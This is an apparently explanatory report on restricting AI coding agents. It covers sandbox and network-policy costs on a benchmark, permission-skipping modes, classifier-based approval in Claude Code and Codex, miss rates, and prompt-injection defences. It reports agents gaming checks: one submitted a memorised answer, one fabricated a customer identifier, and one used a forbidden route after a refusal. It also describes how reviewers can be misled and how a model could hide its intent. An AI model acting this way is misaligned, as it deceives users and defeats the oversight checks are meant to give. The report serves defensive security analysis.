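| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 44.2% | $19.34 | $26.26 | 83% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 | 193% |

Success rates fell by 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5, the smallest loss, and by 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, the largest. Total cost rose by 16.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest increase, and by 167.3% for Grok 4.5, by far the largest. Without restrictions, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar success rates and costs. Under the strict policy, their success rates were still similar, but Grok 4.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. A team choosing between them on an ordinary benchmark would not see this difference.

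Averaged over the twelve pairs, success fell from about 74% to 61% under the second policy, which removed root access, and to 59% under the strict policy. The small additional drop doesn't measure the full effect of read-only folders, because agents without root access already couldn't write to most system folders.

### Impossible tasks and faulty checks

Davidovich and colleagues replayed Terminal-Bench's reference solution for each task under the strict policy, and 50 still worked. For another 32 tasks, the researchers wrote new solutions that complied with the policy.

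The remaining seven tasks had become impossible. Six of them require the agent to write to a protected system folder, for example by installing a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, a model and dataset sharing site that wasn't on the list of approved domains. Agents had solved these seven tasks in nearly nine out of ten unrestricted runs.

Some of the measured loss came from the grading. In five tasks, the automated check looked for the agent's work only where an administrator would have put it. In one of them, the agent had to build the database program SQLite, and no run passed under the strict policy until the researchers made the check look in the project folder as well. The success rate then rose to 80.6%. A company that restricts its agents could make the same mistake in its acceptance tests.

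With the corrected checks, average success on the 82 solvable tasks fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, about half the average drop on the full set. The table shows how those runs ended.

| Policy | Success | Wrong solution | Timeout | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 72.5% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary user | 66.9% | 15.5% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| Strict | 65.1% | 15.5% | 16.4% | 2.7% |

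Timeouts made up about 59% of the additional failures and wrong solutions about 37%. Agents gave up early about as rarely as before. A longer time limit might prevent some of these failures, but it probably wouldn't help the Codex pairs, whose additional failures were almost all wrong solutions delivered on time.

### Estimating the cost before any agent runs

Most of the loss came from the 32 tasks whose reference solution had stopped working. Success on these fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose solution still worked, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The average cost of a run rose to 2.59 times its unrestricted level in the first group and 1.14 times in the second. The two groups had been about equally difficult without restrictions.

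A team can therefore estimate much of a policy's cost without paying for model calls, by rerunning its installation scripts, builds and a sample of recently finished work under the proposed restrictions. Each step that fails points to work that agents will probably find harder, and often to a host or folder that the team could allow. The estimate will be less reliable for kinds of work the team hasn't done before.

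To find out where the extra money went, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strict policy. One task was to compile CompCert, a C compiler. Under the policy, Luna still succeeded in 84% of runs, but the median cost was 2.9 times as high. On the other task, which uses the machine-learning program Caffe, the policy cut the success rate from 90% to 29% and tripled the median cost. The researchers read the restricted runs and attributed the extra cost almost entirely to workarounds, such as building tools from source when the agent couldn't install them. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

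### How agents respond to a denial

About a third of the strict-policy runs with complete records contained at least one refused action. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections, and one had 171. About 62% of refused connections went to a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same run. Agents may not have chosen to make these repeat attempts, because package installers often retry automatically and the records don't distinguish those retries from the agent's own. Agents didn't repeat attempts that failed because of a read-only folder or missing privileges, probably because those errors make clear that retrying won't help.

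Other agents found permitted ways to replace what they were missing. One task required a package for the statistics language R. In 31 of 36 runs, the proxy blocked the main download site, and agents tried other sites until they found the package in an approved repository. Nearly all of them then calculated the right answer, but all 36 runs failed because each agent had installed the package where only its own script could find it, and the final check opened a new R session. Without restrictions, 88.9% of runs had passed.

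Agents rarely stopped, even when stopping would have been the best response. The strict policy made seven tasks impossible. The cost figures for the full set and the 82 solvable tasks imply that Grok 4.5 spent about $48 on those seven under the strict policy, compared with about $1.28 without restrictions. The difference accounts for 60% of its total cost increase. A team could avoid some of this waste by telling the agent which kinds of work the policy rules out and asking it to report such tasks instead of attempting them.

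In 13 runs, agents that couldn't download the dataset still submitted the exact expected count of its tokens (the units of text that models process), and the check accepted it. Davidovich and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answer from training data. This is worse than failing the task, because in real work a plausible number with no calculation behind it could easily mislead the user.

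Agents may be more likely to stop when the only option left looks dangerous. In the Dhuri experiment that made a destructive command available, agents asked a person before using it in 11 of 15 runs without a rules file and in 8 of 15 with one.

### Rerouting and defeating a rule

A workaround is legitimate if it still serves the purpose of the restriction. An agent that can't install a program system-wide and installs it in the project folder instead leaves the operating system untouched, which was the purpose of the restriction. But in another of Dhuri's tests, an agent refused by a web service switches to an older route marked "do not use" and gets the access that the service's owner wanted to prevent.

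*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of the second kind in simulated customer service. The agents had to establish a customer's identity before changing an order or a booking, and some made up an identifier. This gave the identity check an identifier to accept, but the agent still didn't know who the customer was.

Network limits can be harder to judge. Davidovich and colleagues wrote policy-compliant solutions, some of which download a copy of a package from an approved code-hosting site because the package's original site is blocked. This is harmless if the list of approved sites is meant to stop data from reaching unknown servers. But if the company wants its agents to use only software it has vetted, the download defeats that purpose, and the proxy can't detect it. Such a company would do better to run its own package registry than to approve a general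 hosting site.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) is more pessimistic. It concludes from the work of Sah and colleagues that a blocked agent will look for a plan that bypasses the check instead of failing gracefully, though it notes that nobody has replicated the finding. Blocked agents in Boundary-Bench also looked for other plans, but many of those plans complied with the policy. The check in Sah and colleagues' study was also weak. The same small model proposed and reviewed each action, and after three attempts in one turn the system let the last proposal through.

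### Errors that name the limit

The unexplained errors in Boundary-Bench probably made the restrictions more expensive than necessary. Cursor's agents used to repeat blocked commands. They recovered far better once the error message named the limit that had blocked them, though Haugland gives no figures for the improvement.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a similar change. The system it describes checks each tool call against formal rules. The tests used five fairly small models on simulated customer-service tasks, and the system answered a blocked call with either a bare refusal or one that named the broken rule and gave a hint.

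| | No check | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | None | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later completed properly | Not applicable | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The explanation clearly reduced wasted calls. Its effect on completed tasks is less certain, because the two-point difference could be due to chance. Most refused actions never succeeded in either version, including some that the rules always prohibit and that should not have succeeded.

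### Limits of the study

Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of restrictions but not the harm they prevent, so their figures can't show whether a policy is worth having. In a separate test, Sankar and colleagues measured both for agents that could read records but not change them. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecoms part of the test, where ordinary tasks rarely required changing records, success on them stayed at about 75%. As in Boundary-Bench, the effect on legitimate work depended mainly on whether it needed the forbidden action.

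The Boundary-Bench results come from one benchmark, whose tasks often assume that the agent can install system software. An agent fixing a bug in a project with all its packages already installed would probably lose less to enforcement. Small differences in the first table mean little, because each task was run only three times and the comparison between pairs has no error margins.

The results also depend on which coding agent runs the model. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of the unrestricted tasks in Codex but only 34.5% in Grok Build. Anthropic's safety system redirected 29.9% of Claude Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8, as it would for an ordinary customer.

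Accomplish AI, the company that employs all four authors, paid for the study. They have published the code, so other researchers can repeat it.

### The costs of CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL and Progent are research systems that protect agents from prompt injection by restricting their tool calls. Researchers have tested them mostly on office and personal tasks, such as handling email and payments, so their costs are only loosely comparable with those in Boundary-Bench.

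With CaMeL, a model turns the user's request into a program before it reads any outside data. An interpreter runs the program and controls where data can go, so hostile text in an email can't add new steps. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that someone must also document the format of every tool's results beforehand, because the model has to write code that handles a tool's output before receiving any.

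Progent uses a model to write a list of permitted tool calls for each task and update it as the agent works. Ordinary code enforces the list, and any update that would give the agent more access needs approval. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

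Progent and CaMeL both did much worse in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 60 open-ended tasks with four older models. Without a defence or an attack, the models completed between 10% and 60% of the tasks. They completed between 3% and 25% with Progent, and none with CaMeL.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the need to change plans. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to adapt its plan to what it finds, whereas all 60 of theirs do. CaMeL couldn't depart from the program it had written at the start. Progent could update its list, but it often misjudged which tools the agent would need, and by the later steps it had blocked almost all the useful ones.

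Coding has the same difficulty, because an agent often learns which file to change only after a test fails. The strict policy in Boundary-Bench fixed the writable folders and approved hosts in advance but let the agent choose its own steps within those limits. It didn't depend on predicting the agent's plan, which may be one reason it reduced task completion far less.

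## Why users switch permission checks off, and the alternatives

Users who find these checks too burdensome can usually turn them off, and permission prompts are often the first they disable. An agent that asks before each command can't get much done while its user is away. Claude Code and Codex both have a mode in which the agent works without asking.

### What the permission-skipping modes remove

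Claude Code's mode for skipping permission checks is `bypassPermissions`, which users can also turn on with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The equivalent Codex flag, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` or `--yolo` for short, gives the agent what OpenAI calls full access and removes more restrictions than Claude Code's mode does.

| Control | Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` | Codex, full access |
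|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Nearly all gone | Gone |
| Deny rules and blocking hooks | Still apply | Not covered in OpenAI's guidance on approvals |
| Protection of settings files and git data | Gone for the editing tools, unless a deny rule covers the file | Gone |
| Operating-system sandbox | Stays on if the user enabled it, but the agent can leave it without approval | Off |
| Rules on the git server | Unaffected | Unaffected |

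Blocking hooks still apply in Claude Code, so Anthropic presents them as a way to enforce a policy that users can't bypass by changing modes. The exception for mods applies here too.

Claude Code also still prompts the user when an action matches an ask rule or when an `rm` command would delete the user's home directory or the whole disk. In a terminal, the user has two minutes to answer before Claude Code refuses the deletion. Anthropic warns that this deletion check can miss some commands, and since version 2.1.311 users can turn it off as well.

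OpenAI doesn't explain in that guidance whether hooks and forbidden prefix rules still apply under full access. Trębacz and colleagues describe full access as a mode in which the environment enforces no rules, although they are mainly discussing the sandbox. A team that depends on a Codex hook should test it in this mode with a harmless command that the hook forbids.

Claude Code makes the mode slightly harder to start by accident. It shows a warning the first time, and on Linux and macOS it normally refuses to start in this mode under an administrator account. It also ignores any project setting that would turn the mode on, so a stranger's repository can't turn off the prompts.

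Users who only want to stop the prompts can keep the other checks by running Codex with `--ask-for-approval never`, which leaves its sandbox on, or Claude Code in `dontAsk` mode. The agent may then fail at a task because it lacks access.

### How often users approve and skip

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the most detailed figures on these habits. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with the roughly 93% Anthropic reported earlier that year, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work.

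Anthropic concludes that many users read plans but approve individual commands without reading them. That is plausible, but a plan also gives a user more to disagree with, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode. The share of users who work this way may differ, because people who run many sessions are counted many times. Some of those sessions presumably ran in containers, as Anthropic recommends, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

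Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Clicking "don't ask again" for `npm test` saves a rule for that command only, which may be sensible, so the 62% can't be read as the share of users who have given up on permission checks.

The allow rules are more worrying. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule of their own for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a whole programming language with a rule such as `Bash(python:*)`. A Python program can start any other program, so such a rule gives the agent almost as much freedom as allowing every shell command. It's unclear whether the 5% and 43% refer to all users or only to those with a rule of their own. Even if they refer only to those with their own rule, about 24% of all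 active command-line users had a rule this broad. The share of users who write their own rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority let Codex run any command starting with `python` outside the sandbox. One employee's settings always allowed the command that starts another copy of Codex without a sandbox or approvals.

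Trębacz and colleagues say users switch permission checks off largely because of the friction of approvals. Many requests are for mundane network calls or short scripts, and a long background task can stall on any of them. Frustrated users then switch to full access, write a broad rule, or approve commands without understanding them. Each response leaves less protection than the prompts were supposed to provide.

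Some users also stop reviewing each action and instead interrupt the agent when it goes off course. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. This approach requires users to notice problems in time, which becomes harder as commands get longer and several agents work at once.

### The study of 1,053 testers

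A 97% approval rate isn't enough to determine how many dangerous commands users would catch, because it doesn't show how many of the commands were dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment before making its alternative, auto mode, the default.

It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not that the study concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran.

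The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

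Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped by itself.

Testers also caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's results didn't change with session length. The testers' decline is the best direct evidence for approval fatigue, although those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point.

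There is good reason to doubt the size of the gap, because the testers were not protecting files or data they cared about. In a test environment, they could reasonably assume that a strange command would do no real harm, and approving it was the quickest way to finish the job. Developers working on their own projects would probably be more careful, but even if they caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only about 54%.

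Anthropic also ran the comparison to evaluate its own product, and published it in an announcement that argued for making that product the default. The results don't include how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Separate tests suggest that auto mode blocks few harmless commands, but they used different data. The dangerous commands in the study were meant to be obvious, and real ones may look much more like ordinary work.

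Anthropic found a similar pattern in actual use. Its researchers had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and if they tend to choose manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both methods worked equally well.

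### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode sends an action to the classifier only if simpler checks don't settle it. Anthropic gives an example from its incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by name and tried to delete them. Auto mode would handle that request in these steps:

1. Claude Code checks its hooks and permission rules. A deny rule would block the deletion, and an ask rule would make Claude Code ask the user. A narrow allow rule can approve an action immediately. Claude Code ignores rules as broad as `Bash(python*)` while auto mode is on, because they would let most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
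2. Claude Code runs most read-only actions and edits to ordinary project files without further review, since the user can inspect the edits with git. Listing the branches passes here. Deleting them does not.
3. The classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it finds no danger, the action runs.
4. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier gets the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. Here it would block the deletion, because the request was vague and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.
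5. Claude Code tells the agent why it refused, along with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.

The quick check keeps costs down because the classifier has to reason only about the few actions that look suspicious.

In Anthropic's original design from March 2026, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from talking the classifier into approving something, and omitting the results keeps hostile text in a web page or file away from the classifier.

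A drawback of this is that if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a list or made it up. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. The classifier then missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

A separate check scans tool results for hostile instructions before the agent reads them. It adds a warning when it finds something suspicious, but doesn't remove the text.

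If the agent delegates part of its work to a subagent, the classifier reviews the assignment first. Otherwise, the subagent's instructions could appear to come from the user. The classifier also reviews each of the subagent's actions and its final report.

In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action at that prompt. In March, Claude Code ended a non-interactive run that reached either limit, because there was no user to ask, but it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Claude Code also refuses an action if the classifier returns no usable verdict.

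### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. An employee had refused each overeager action during the session, or someone had flagged it later.

| | Quick check only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
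| Attempts to send data out missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents most unnecessary blocks but lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. Blocking one harmless call in 250 is tolerable because the agent usually finds another way to proceed. Missing 17% of overeager actions is more serious, and with only 52 examples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force push. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each improvement outweighed the gains. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a big improvement for people who skip all checks, but arguably worse for people who review each action carefully.

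Anthropic has since changed the classifier, which now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default instead of Sonnet 4.6. It now also receives the user's CLAUDE.md, as well as the state of the git repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. Before a push, it now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

The classifier is also designed never to approve sending confidential data outside, even if the user asks. A user who wants to send it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This addresses the weakness that the February 2026 exercise exposed, where the harmful instruction came from the user, but it works only if the classifier recognises that a command would upload confidential data.

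Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after some of these improvements, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic's August announcement includes no new result for the 52 overeager actions.

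One change loosened the default policy. In March, the classifier blocked direct pushes to the main branch. It now lets the agent push to any branch of the repository it is working in, including main, unless the contents break another rule or the branch's name marks it as a deployment target. A user who relied on auto mode to protect main needs an ask rule, a deny rule or, preferably, branch protection on the server.

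### A binding verdict from a fallible model

Claude Code enforces the classifier's verdict, so the agent must comply with it. But the verdict comes from a language model, which can misread a request just as the agent can.

Small error rates add up here too. If the misses were independent, a 17% miss rate would let at least one of ten overeager actions through about 84% of the time. A deny rule can also have gaps, but it produces the same result every time, so a team can find a gap by testing and close it.

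However, the classifier can make distinctions that no fixed rule could. At Anthropic, an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked this because the role didn't match the request.

Auto mode also partly enforces rules that the user states only in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block a push that it would otherwise allow. A similar check might have stopped Replit's agent during Jason Lemkin's code freeze. But the classifier finds these rules by rereading the conversation each time, so, like the agent, it can lose them when Claude Code summarises a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

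### Codex's Auto-review

Codex also lets a second model answer approval requests, but only for actions that would otherwise have required the user's approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its limits stay the same.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Those that the permission rules and built-in exemptions don't settle | Requests to leave the sandbox, and other calls that need approval |
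| Sandbox for everything else | Only if the user turns it on | Yes |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages, most tool calls and CLAUDE.md | User messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the agent's visible messages |
| After repeated refusals | Claude Code asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Codex stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
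| No usable verdict | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run |

Codex's reviewer can also run read-only commands to look things up, though it rarely does. It can use the tool results to check whether a job or file is the one the user meant. Those results may contain hostile text, which is why Anthropic withholds them from its own classifier.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. The reviewer instead approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

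On synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, the injection catch rate fell to 90.2%, though they considered most of the additional misses minor. These results aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from real incidents.

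OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system ever to provide firm guarantees. They also warn that it won't defend against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times against each model, using the same browser tools for both products.

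| Model | Successful attacks with no reviewer | Successful attacks with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's recent models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The difference between 0% and 5.83% that Anthropic highlights comes mostly from the models. Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost none left to stop. Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards.

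### Choosing between prompts, classifiers and sandboxes

A user on an ordinary laptop has four main ways to work:

| Way of working | What can stop a harmful action | Main inconvenience | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The user | Constant interruptions | Users stop reading the prompts |
| Skip the prompts | Deny rules, hooks and limits around the agent | Almost none | Nothing reviews the remaining actions |
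| Let a classifier decide | A second model | Extra model calls and some wrong refusals | The model misjudges what the user wanted |
| Use a sandbox with few prompts | The operating system | Setup, and commands that fail for lack of access | Harm that the sandbox's limits allow |

Approving each action makes sense for short, high-stakes tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important production systems themselves. The tester study suggests that people approving actions over hours of routine work will miss most of the dangerous requests, even if developers do better than the testers did.

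Skipping the prompts on a laptop is hard to justify now that a classifier gives users nearly the same freedom. Anthropic no longer charges users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's model calls, and auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But early adopters may have been more productive anyway, and the extra pull requests give reviewers more work.

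A sandbox and a classifier complement each other. The sandbox limits what a command can do even if the classifier misjudges it, and the classifier can flag an action that the sandbox would allow, such as a push to the wrong repository. Sandboxing also removes most routine prompts, so the user can consider the remaining requests to leave the sandbox more carefully. When auto mode and the sandbox are both on, the classifier approves network hosts for one command at a time, which is narrower than adding them to the settings permanently.

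Users can still keep prompts for the few actions they always want to see. An ask rule such as `Bash(git push *)` makes Claude Code ask before running any matching command, even in auto mode. Most edits inside the project skip the classifier, so a team that wants to stop the agent from editing its tests still needs a deny rule or a read-only mount.

### Skipping prompts inside an isolated environment

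Skipping prompts is much easier to justify in a container or virtual machine. A prompt protects whatever the next command could damage or reveal. If the agent works on a copy of the project, with no valuable credentials and no unrestricted internet access, there is little to protect, and the user can discard the environment if something goes wrong. Prompts would also defeat the purpose of leaving the agent to work unattended.

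Anthropic requires this kind of isolation for `--dangerously-skip-permissions` but treats it as an extra precaution for auto mode. OpenAI advises people whose containers can't run Codex's own sandbox to set up the container to provide the isolation, then run Codex in it with full access.

However, few useful environments are completely empty. The agent needs a login to contact its model, and it often has a writable project folder and a token for the git server. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore recommend running without checks in a development container only for trusted repositories. The container also can't prevent a bad push if the agent has a valid token for the server.

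A team should therefore check what the agent can still reach before removing the prompts. If the environment holds only a disposable copy of public code, a classifier would add little. If the agent has private code, network access or a token that can change something outside the environment, leaving auto mode on makes sense. The classifier rarely interrupts anyone, and it may stop an upload or a remote deletion that the container would allow. Deny rules are useful in either case.

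### Settings that users can't override

A company may not want each developer to make these decisions alone. Codex lets administrators set defaults, which users can change, and requirements, which they can't. OpenAI uses both for its own employees. This is a shortened version of the configuration in its May 2026 account, OpenAI's *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*:

```toml
# config.toml (defaults)
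approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"
sandbox_workspace_write.writable_roots = ["~/development"]

# requirements.toml (requirements)
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
allowed_web_search_modes = ["cached"]

[experimental_network]
enabled = true
denied_domains = ["pastebin.com"]
allowed_domains = ["login.microsoftonline.com", "*.openai.com"]
```

The list of sandbox modes leaves out full access, so employees can't select it. Web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of live ones, which reduces the risk of prompt injection. The network rules allow two groups of domains and block a site where anyone can publish text. Codex needs approval for any other domain.

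In this example, auto-review is a default that employees can switch off if they prefer to answer approval requests themselves. Doing so doesn't weaken the sandbox. The other default lets the agent write to every project in the employee's `~/development` folder, not just the current one. This avoids many access requests, but a mistake in one project can damage another.

OpenAI also lets certain commands, such as those for viewing pull requests, run outside the sandbox without approval. It requires employees to sign in through the company's workspace, where its administrators' controls apply. Its security team gets logs of approvals, refusals and blocked connections, and uses another AI agent to sort alerts before a person reviews them.

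Other companies can set similar limits. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains that Codex downloads an organisation's requirements when someone signs in on a Business or Enterprise plan. Its example also restricts the approval policy to `on-request`, which rules out the setting under which Codex never asks for approval. Administrators can set different requirements for different groups of users, and Codex prevents users from selecting a conflicting value in its menus.

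In Claude Code, an administrator can block bypass mode by setting `disableBypassPermissionsMode` to `"disable"` in managed settings. Anthropic notes that individual users can put the same line in their own settings to keep themselves out of the mode. Even with the mode blocked, a developer in manual mode can still write a rule such as `Bash(python:*)` and get much the same result. To prevent that, the administrator can also set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from everywhere except the managed settings.

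These settings govern only the product they belong to. A developer who can install software may use another agent, so a company that needs a firm limit also has to control what runs on its machines. Offering a convenient alternative to skipping the checks helps too. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning off permission checks. The classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May.
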